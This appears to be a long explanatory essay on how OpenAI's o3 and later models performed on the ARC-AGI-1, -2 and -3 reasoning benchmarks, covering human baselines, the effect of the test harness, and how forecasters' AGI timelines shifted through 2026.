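Without Python, o3 did slightly better, at 77.1%. Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 looked for the colour with the largest number. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but the rule fitted both demonstrations because the out-of-place colour's label happened to be consistently smaller or larger. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.

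If only correct grids with the intended rule count, o3 solved about 55% of the test grids. For people, the figure is about 67%, assuming the rules that the researchers could not classify were like the rest. These unclassified rules made up 19% of the rules for people's correct answers. If none of them was the intended rule, the figure drops to 54%, so the size of the human lead is uncertain. The classifications were fairly reliable, with pairs of annotators agreeing about 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules. The models' stated rules matched their grids in more than 90% of the cases examined.

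The comparison was also uneven, because people saw coloured pictures while the models received digits. A person working from digits might also notice their order. When the models received pictures instead, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it. With Python, though, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids. It often found the rule but could not produce the correct answer, much as Bober-Irizar had argued about large grids.

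These findings partly answer Mitchell's question about abstraction, but not the one in her footnote. OpenAI had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC, so deliberate ARC training cannot explain its shortcuts. A model can pick up on the order of digits without having practised on such puzzles.

But ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen its puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are free to download, so they did not test o3. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

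If a model got either all of a puzzle's grids right or none of them, those two figures would be almost the same. If it instead had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these extremes, which suggests that models often apply a rule that works on only some grids, or make mistakes when applying the right one.

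Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. The representations grouped more by operation than by concepts like "inside and outside". Because the puzzles were new, memory of particular answers cannot explain the scores, though the models may have learned the operations partly from older puzzles in the same style.

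## The harder successor tests

Harder, unfamiliar puzzles could show whether o3-preview's ability extended beyond familiar ones. ARC Prize launched a test of such puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Leading AI models at first scored close to zero on both, which sceptics could cite against o3 and its successors. By November 2026 the best models had scored above 95% on both.

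### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Like ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles made of coloured grids and allows two guesses. It has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize matched the three sets so that average human accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point.

As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-2*, one fault of the older test was that brute force could solve much of it. Together, the entries to the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private set, mostly by searching through combinations of simple operations. ARC Prize removed every puzzle that those entries had solved. The new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more rules at once.

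ARC Prize also studied where reasoning models went wrong and designed puzzles around three weaknesses. One was interpreting symbols, or objects that stand for something else. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and the solver must colour each shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. According to ARC Prize, models checked such puzzles for symmetry and mirror images but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning.

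Models also had trouble combining rules, though they could usually find and apply a single rule that covered the whole grid. One of the new puzzles requires the solver to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.

The remaining weakness was in applying rules that depend on context. In one puzzle, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of each shape's outline.

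### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

Most of the evidence suggests that ARC Prize did not create ARC-AGI-2 in response to o3, although it released the harder test three months after o3 beat the original. According to its December 2024 report on o3-preview, work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, while the later paper gives late 2021. Both dates come from the organisers, but Chollet had also told Patel about the plan in public in June 2024, and the first round of human testing took place that November, before OpenAI announced o3.

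Chollet also predicted the result in ARC Prize's report on the day of the announcement, writing that early data suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% with no training. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 did not amount to AGI and that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed "some very easy tasks". He had likewise told Patel six months earlier that a solution without tricks would be a huge milestone but probably not AGI.

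The charge still has some force in two respects. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so the puzzles designed around their weaknesses cannot date from 2022. Also, a system will almost inevitably do badly on a test built around the failures of its kind. The low scores therefore confirm that the weaknesses were real but are a poor guide to how often those weaknesses matter elsewhere. ARC Prize's human study limits this objection, since the designers had to use puzzles that people could solve.

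ARC Prize also changed the target for its contest. In December 2024 it had promised to keep the main prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%. No entry had done that on ARC-AGI-1 when ARC Prize replaced it with the much harder ARC-AGI-2. The threshold stayed at 85%, and the prize rose by $100,000 to $700,000. The change did not affect o3-preview, which could not have entered because it was a closed commercial model.

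### What o3 scored on the new test

ARC Prize had not measured o3-preview directly on the full ARC-AGI-2 test, so it estimated the model's scores from puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1. These puzzles may not have been typical, because ARC Prize tended to put newly written ones in the private sets. A month later, ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the semi-private set.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Basis of the ARC-AGI-2 score |
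|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 75.7% | About 4% | Estimate |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | 87.5% | Up to 15–20% | Estimate, at thousands of dollars per puzzle |
| Released o3 (low) | 41% | 1.9% | Measured |
| Released o3 (medium) | 53% | 2.9% | Measured |

At high reasoning effort, the released o3 answered only 15 of the 120 puzzles, too few for a reliable score, and got about one right.

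All these figures are below Chollet's 30%, but the lowest ones carry little information. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores under 5% as meaningful, since a system can solve a few puzzles by luck or crude rules. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, just below the released o3, although it had scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to o3's 53%. In spring 2025 ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to rank AI systems, and ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive tool.

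The sceptical reading rests on a comparison with people. ARC Prize's average human score was 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while o3-preview scored 75.7% on the first and an estimated 4% on the second. If the model had solved the first test the way people do, its ability should have carried over about as well as theirs. The four-point human drop is only approximate because the two averages come from different groups, but it is far smaller than the model's drop of roughly 70 points.

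Someone with a short timeline could reply that a puzzle with many steps exaggerates small differences in reliability. Suppose a puzzle takes eight steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. A solver that gets each step right 75% of the time will solve only 10% of such puzzles, but one that gets each step right 97% of the time will solve 78%. On this view, o3 had much of the necessary ability, and further training of the same kind would raise its successors' scores quickly. The low scores of 2025 were therefore consistent with both short and long timelines.

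### Whether the human standard is 60% or 100%

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. 62% of the attempts succeeded, and the median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes. Neither people's occupations nor their experience with maths, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did.

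The launch announcement gave two human scores for the finished test, 100% for the panel and 60% for its average member. The 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. That score was guaranteed because ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that fewer than two people solved. A panel can also score 100% when its members score much lower individually. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.6% of the time.

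ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which made the new test look slightly easier. But the 98% was the score of one person who had attempted the whole private set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, pointed out this mismatch and argued that the comparable figure for ARC-AGI-2 was 53% or lower. A chart in the technical paper showed that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle, out of the 9 or 10 who tried each one according to the launch announcement.

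The estimate is sensitive to that second number. The January 2026 version of the paper gives a range of 2 to 10 people per puzzle, and an average of 6.5 would make the success rate 74%. The paper reports that people succeeded in 75% of attempts when it aggregates the results by puzzle, but according to the post, the easier training puzzles may have raised this figure.

The study may have underestimated what a patient person can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn the most by skipping the hard ones. On the other hand, some very hard puzzles probably got through the filter. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, a group of nine will include at least two solvers about 26% of the time.

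ARC Prize's 60% is therefore a reasonable estimate of a typical person's score, with a plausible range of about 50% to 75%. The 100% figure shows only that people can solve the puzzles. Chollet's forecast that a smart person would score over 95% remains untested, because the study gave no participant a whole evaluation set. The choice of human figure doesn't change the verdict on o3, which fell far short of all of them, but it does change the date at which later models caught up.

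### The climb to 95%

The scores began to rise within months. In the contest that ended in November 2025, a team from the chip company NVIDIA reached 24% with a small model, at $0.20 a puzzle. In ARC Prize's December results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and Poetiq, a start-up whose software refines the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, according to the forum post on the human baseline.

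At medium effort, the released o3 cost $2.52 a puzzle and scored 2.9%. About eight months later, a commercial model scored 50 points higher at a slightly lower price. More spending per puzzle cannot explain that gain, although it may explain part of Poetiq's.

The later commercial scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, where they appear under the name of each model or family.

| Reported | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
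|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3 (medium) | 2.9% |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA's contest entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (contest winner) | 91.25% |

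The contest entries were scored on the private set and the commercial models on the semi-private set. Scores on the public set tend to be higher. The Decoder reported that Poetiq reached 75% on the public set in December 2025 with GPT-5.2, for under $8 a puzzle. AI passed the lowest estimate of average human performance that month and had passed all of the estimates by June 2026. The best score is still about five puzzles out of 120 short of 100%.

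The forum post discussed two reasons why people did so poorly, one of which was that some puzzles might have two or three equally good answers. The post also predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, so few of the puzzles can be too ambiguous to solve in two guesses, unless models have learned which answers the designers prefer.

Two later models scored about the same as versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 but higher on ARC-AGI-2. Beam 1.0, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1, close to o3-preview's low-compute score, and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, against an estimated 4% for o3-preview. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, with 53.5%, and scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2, against 2.9% for o3. The later models may have become better at long chains of steps, or they may have benefited from practice on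 the new puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's public sets, which ARC Prize published after OpenAI had trained o3-preview.

The contest results are harder to attribute to large companies' resources. In 2025, entries had to solve 240 puzzles in 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%. With 120 puzzles, the margin of error is about five points, so the winning program would probably pass 85% on a fresh set too. The result also settled who won the main prize, which the organisers had decided to give to the top scorer even if no one reached 85%, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes 2026 as the test's final year in the contest.

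Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Like the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1, it partly succeeded without having broad ability.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize replaced single puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in late March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

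The test is meant to measure four abilities that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tested only partly or not at all: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning the moves to reach it. To prevent success by luck, ARC Prize ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and rejected games in which these programs got past the introductory level.

On each level, a system gets full credit if it matches the human baseline for number of moves and 25% if it takes twice as many, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). This fits a rule that squares the ratio of human moves to the system's moves. Under that rule, a model that finished every level with the same ratio of moves to the baseline would score 62.7% if it used about 26% more moves than the baseline, and 7.8% if it used about 3.6 times as many. In practice, low scores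 also reflect levels that the model never finishes.

Under this rule, a model can write any amount of reasoning between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore penalises trial and error in the game but leaves out computing costs, which were much debated for o3-preview. ARC Prize publishes those costs separately.

In a July 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the best program, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 12.58%. Vahdati and colleagues contrast this with the results of more than 1,200 people, who played over 3,900 games, mostly with success. When the full test came out, every leading commercial model scored below 1%. The organisers said this showed how far AI remained from human adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

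The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 game runs by the two models and attributed their failures to three recurring kinds of reasoning error. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so capable elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

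### How much of the score belonged to the harness

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) instead attributed the low score to the harness, the software around the model during the test. The company wrote that the score had been puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, and completed a Pokémon game. When OpenAI changed two settings, the model's scores tripled. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

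One setting kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other was compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. Without retained reasoning, a model loses most of its analysis after each move, which is a severe handicap in a game whose later levels depend on rules the player worked out earlier.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that OpenAI had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

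The argument reversed in September, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The costs below are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
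| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Buntz's (2026) *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* led with the lower score and described the adapter as specific to OpenAI. Faisal later wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% "only with a special test setup". Sceptical coverage now attributed much of a high score to the harness, as OpenAI had done with a low score in July.

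The custom adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, lets the model remember its own reasoning, as any human player does, but gives it no information about the games. Extra reasoning effort added 24 points to Astra's score with the standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. This suggests that much of the effort under the standard harness went into working out again what the model had already understood. Losing its earlier reasoning would set Astra back considerably, because it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of the state of play.

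The harness cannot explain the whole result, either, because the model itself had improved a great deal. Similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July, leaving it far below Astra. On the standard harness, Astra scored eight times the 7.8% that ARC Prize had recorded for Sol two months earlier. Astra also gained more than Sol from having memory.

The case for the standard harness is that it lets people compare models from different companies on the same terms. The scores as of the end of 2026 show how much the choice of harness affects results. The first column comes from Faisal and ARC Prize's report on Astra, and the second gives the best score on any harness.

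| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when models may use their own company's adapter. The standard harness is the same for every model but lowers their scores unequally, by about 17 points for Fable 5.2 and about 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The adapter scores are better evidence of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, because people keep their memories while they play.

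Contest entries are further from solving the test. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Entries play hidden games and run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the best-paper prize with a harness that records everything the model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code, which again suggests that memory is a bottleneck. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that scores depend on perception rather than planning. If so, the test partly misses its aim, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes the intended challenge as reasoning rather than perception.

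### Chollet's criterion for AGI

On the day the o3 scores came out, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". ARC Prize adopted this idea in March 2025 and described AGI as the point when no such tasks are left to find. A year later it called the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

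By this standard, a harder test is a way to check whether the gap has closed, so publishing one does not count as moving the goalposts. The drawback is that no test result can establish that AGI has arrived, because somebody might still devise another task that is easy for people and hard for AI. A single task of that kind is enough to show that AGI has not arrived.

Outsiders can see that such tasks are becoming harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before an AI system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months. The tests also took more work to make. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers set up a game studio and wrote their own game software, and found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The shrinking intervals overstate the trend somewhat, because AI companies paid far more attention to ARC in 2026 than in 2019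 and may have trained for it.

In December 2026, ARC Prize had no published test that was easy for ordinary people and hard for the best AI systems. Even the standard-harness score of 81.2% is not low. But Chollet's criterion covers every kind of task, so AI could do well on all the grid puzzles and small games that people find easy and still not meet it.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require people to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In spring 2026, when leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the organisers had already written that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach.

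ARC-AGI-4 will fit Chollet's criterion only if ordinary people do well on it, and most people have never had a paradigm-shifting idea. If the test asks for small inventions that most people manage easily, and AI systems fail, Chollet will have shown that the gap between people and AI remains. If most people fail too, a low AI score will have no bearing on his criterion. ARC-AGI-2 was already a borderline case, since the average person failed about four puzzles in ten.

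Success at tasks people find difficult also doesn't count towards AGI under this criterion. Faisal reports that the organisers discussed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They said the proof drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration, and treated it as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through a problem once someone has stated it formally. An AI system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short of AGI by Chollet's standard if someone could think of an easy task that it failed.

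## Whether forecasts and stated views moved

Few people published predicted dates for AGI both shortly before and shortly after December 2024. The two forecasters with the fullest records moved their dates in opposite directions, and neither attributed the change to o3's ARC-AGI score. Sceptics with long timelines rarely gave dates. This is too little evidence to show that the result left both sides' views unchanged, and Chollet, the best-known critic of language models in this dispute, did shorten his timeline.

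### A survey that was open when o3 came out

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey of 421 people that happened to be open when OpenAI announced o3. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the announcement came about three weeks after it opened. The survey asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks and several other measures, such as AI companies' revenue. Forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally more bullish than earlier ones.

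DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain this, since it came out on the survey's last day. But the survey's five benchmarks included FrontierMath, not ARC-AGI. The median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was lower than the score OpenAI then reported for o3, a year before the forecast deadline. Anyone who answered later had to give a higher number, whatever they thought about AGI. The early and late respondents were also different people, whom the organisers had recruited through social media, a mailing list and personal contacts.

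Forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The forecasters still disagreed about when AGI would arrive, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about what the scores meant.

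### The forecasts that lengthened in 2025

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will arrive. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the site's forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, a delay of 28 months. His figures begin after the o3 announcement, so we cannot tell from them whether forecasters reacted to it.

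Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3, and that he was among those who got excited. He attributes the shift to the new reasoning models in general and does not single out the ARC-AGI score.

He also explains why the mood changed later that year. Many people had hoped that training on maths and programming would make models better at work that is harder to check, but the new models did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking, which companies could not keep extending at the same rate. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this experience with reasoning models had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

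### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published unusually detailed records of their forecasts. Both worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

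| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before o3 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo did not change his forecast date in the month after o3, but he then moved it later by a year. He said the main reason was Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which involves estimating when AI will master a demanding benchmark and then adding time for everything that separates the benchmark from real work. He suspected that news of a slowdown in pre-training had made him more receptive to the argument.

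In December 2024, Lifland moved his date three years earlier. He credited early versions of a forecasting model he was working on and higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. He did not name ARC-AGI, and because his entry gives only the month, he may have made the change before 20 December. Benchmark results had also changed his forecast in July 2022, when he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on a maths test and a general knowledge test.

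By January 2026 Lifland was back at 2035, and Kokotajlo's date was more than three years later than it had been before o3. The gap between their dates had shrunk from eight years to about four. But in 2024 both already expected AGI within roughly a decade, so their reactions to o3 are weak evidence of how people with long timelines responded.

Greenblatt wrote in June 2024 that ARC was a poor guide to progress towards transformative AI, which implied that a high score would not change his views much. His later explanation, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), was consistent with this, as it relies on trends in the length of software tasks that models can complete. He took progress on or slightly above the trend as a reason to expect fairly fast progress for longer, but he saw no particular reason to expect it to become qualitatively faster over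 the next two years.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Ten days after the o3 announcement, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

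To complete the tasks, AI would have to follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies, and draft legal briefs without inventing cases. It would also have to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

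Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of those last three. A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. Different systems can do different tasks, but ten separate specialist programs would not count. The guide to reasonable resources for each task is $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work.

The announcement says that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. If Brundage cared only about how much money went to his preferred charity, he would need at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. But in early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance. A related Metaculus question put the chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel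 before 2030 at 99%, so the doubts were mostly about whether AI would manage eight tasks by 2027.

The bet is still open. Brundage's position has probably improved since then, because GPT-6.2 Astra's full score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI can now learn unfamiliar games quickly, although the model had a special harness. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* also reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026. The judges will have to decide whether any of these solutions counts as a paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no human involvement.

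The bet shows what two people believed, but it is poor evidence that o3 changed either view. The tasks came from lists Marcus had drawn up in 2023 and 2024, and the announcement mentions neither o3 nor ARC-AGI. Marcus had also bet against rapid progress before. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disputed this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the bet to $10 million.

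Soon after o3, Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, predicted with high confidence that there would be no AGI in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year. These predictions are consistent with his earlier ones, but they only rule out AGI by a nearby deadline, so someone could keep making them even if the date he expected AGI moved by decades.

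### What Chollet and Knoop had said would change their minds

Chollet had been more specific about what would count against his view. In June 2024 Patel asked him what a future GPT-5 would have to do to convince him that it was on the path to AGI. He said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He added that this would impress him in any AI technique, not only language models.

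This standard concerns how a model behaves across many tasks, so no single test could fully show that a model meets it. His "quite possibly" about a score of 80% was easier to check. o3-preview scored above 80% in its high-compute run, but it had been trained on public puzzles, so it may not have met his condition that nobody train the model to anticipate the test. Chollet then called the result a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI. Both statements fit his earlier answer, because a system can be on the way to AGI without being AGI.

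Knoop said that the longer ARC survived with a large prize attached, the stronger the argument would become that progress had stalled and new ideas were necessary. By the same reasoning, a quick defeat would be evidence against a stall, and o3-preview's scores came out about six months after the contest opened. Knoop later claimed that o3 marked the end of relying on pre-training alone, so he still held that new ideas were necessary but counted reasoning models as one of them.

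Neither man had said how far his expected date for AGI would move. When Patel asked whether a high score from a large model would change their views on AGI, Knoop replied that it was "really going to be motivating" and then talked about the contest's rules. Patel defended language models in the conversation but said he was playing devil's advocate, so it's hard to tell whether his view had changed when he argued in 2025 that AGI was not "right around the corner".

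### Chollet's shorter timeline

Chollet gave no date for AGI in that interview, but he seemed to think it was some way off. He called language models "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said that OpenAI had set back progress by perhaps five to ten years. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

In 2025 Chollet, a leading critic of scaling, shortened his AGI forecast from perhaps ten years to perhaps five. A writer who reported the change on the Effective Altruism Forum admired his case against language models but found the new date "extremely dubious". If the ten-year estimate dated from 2024, his expected date moved from about 2034 to about 2030. That is nearly the same date as the one held by Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, whose median was also around 2030 by the end of 2025.

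Chollet's comments on o3 suggest a reason for the change, although they don't mention his timeline. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", which earlier models had lacked, but that it showed rather little about how close a system was to human intelligence. Someone who had seen this ability as the main missing piece would naturally expect AGI sooner once it had appeared, even in a weak form. This would make ARC-AGI important to the change, but it is an inference. Chollet had also started a company to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which gave him another reason to think his preferred approach could work soon.

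Chollet's explanation of what language models lack changed much less than his timeline. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that the era of simply scaling up models was over and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), which accompanied the launch of ARC-AGI-3, still presents his work as an alternative to scaling what already works. His theory was that progress needed new ideas, and by his own account some of those ideas had now arrived, so he could shorten his timeline without abandoning the theory.

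### People who credited the ARC score

The clearest statement that the ARC result changed someone's mind comes from tobycrisford, a forum commenter who had found Chollet's arguments convincing. He called the ARC performance "a huge update for me". He had previously given fairly significant probabilities both to AGI being impossible this century and to its arriving very soon. After o3, he thought it much less plausible that AGI was 100 years away. He gave no figures, but unlike most of the professional forecasters, he said what had changed his mind.

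Others in the same discussion changed their views less. One said he was updating less than most people and kept his timeline in the 2030s, which tobycrisford thought was still pretty close. Another had been excited by the result until he learned that o3 had written about 43 million words per puzzle in the high-compute run.

Bengio also credited ARC-AGI explicitly, in his note to the *International AI Safety Report*, but he attached no date for AGI to it.

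### Where they stood in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his stated view more than any other company leader. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in autumn 2024 that AGI could come "as soon as 10 years" and in January 2025 that it was "probably 3–5 years away". The first phrase suggests the earliest possible date and the second a best guess, so the change is at least as large as it looks. The article does not connect it to ARC-AGI, and Google was developing its own reasoning models. In June 2026 he said AGI was "only a few years out", so his estimate had stayed short while many others lengthened and then shortened again.

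In January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 he said that "we are, like, in the singularity now". Altman runs a company that sells AI, but some sceptics have changed their views too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn certain obvious facts about the physical world from text. He now expects AGI in "several years".

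The AI Futures Project's timelines shortened slightly between April and the middle of 2026. Its members estimated that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In a podcast recorded that July, Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Some long-timeline forecasts have lost part of their support but have not yet been proved wrong. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and none in sight. The first reason it listed was that leading models did poorly on tests such as ARC-AGI-2, where leading models now score above 95%. The prediction could still come true for the other reasons listed, which include the basic errors models make in everyday use, and its date is still three years away.

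## Which explanations were tested and which only protected a view

People with short timelines and people with long ones both explained o3-preview's scores in ways that fitted what they already believed. An explanation that protects a view can still be correct, so it helps to ask which ones led to checkable predictions.

### Repairs that predict something new

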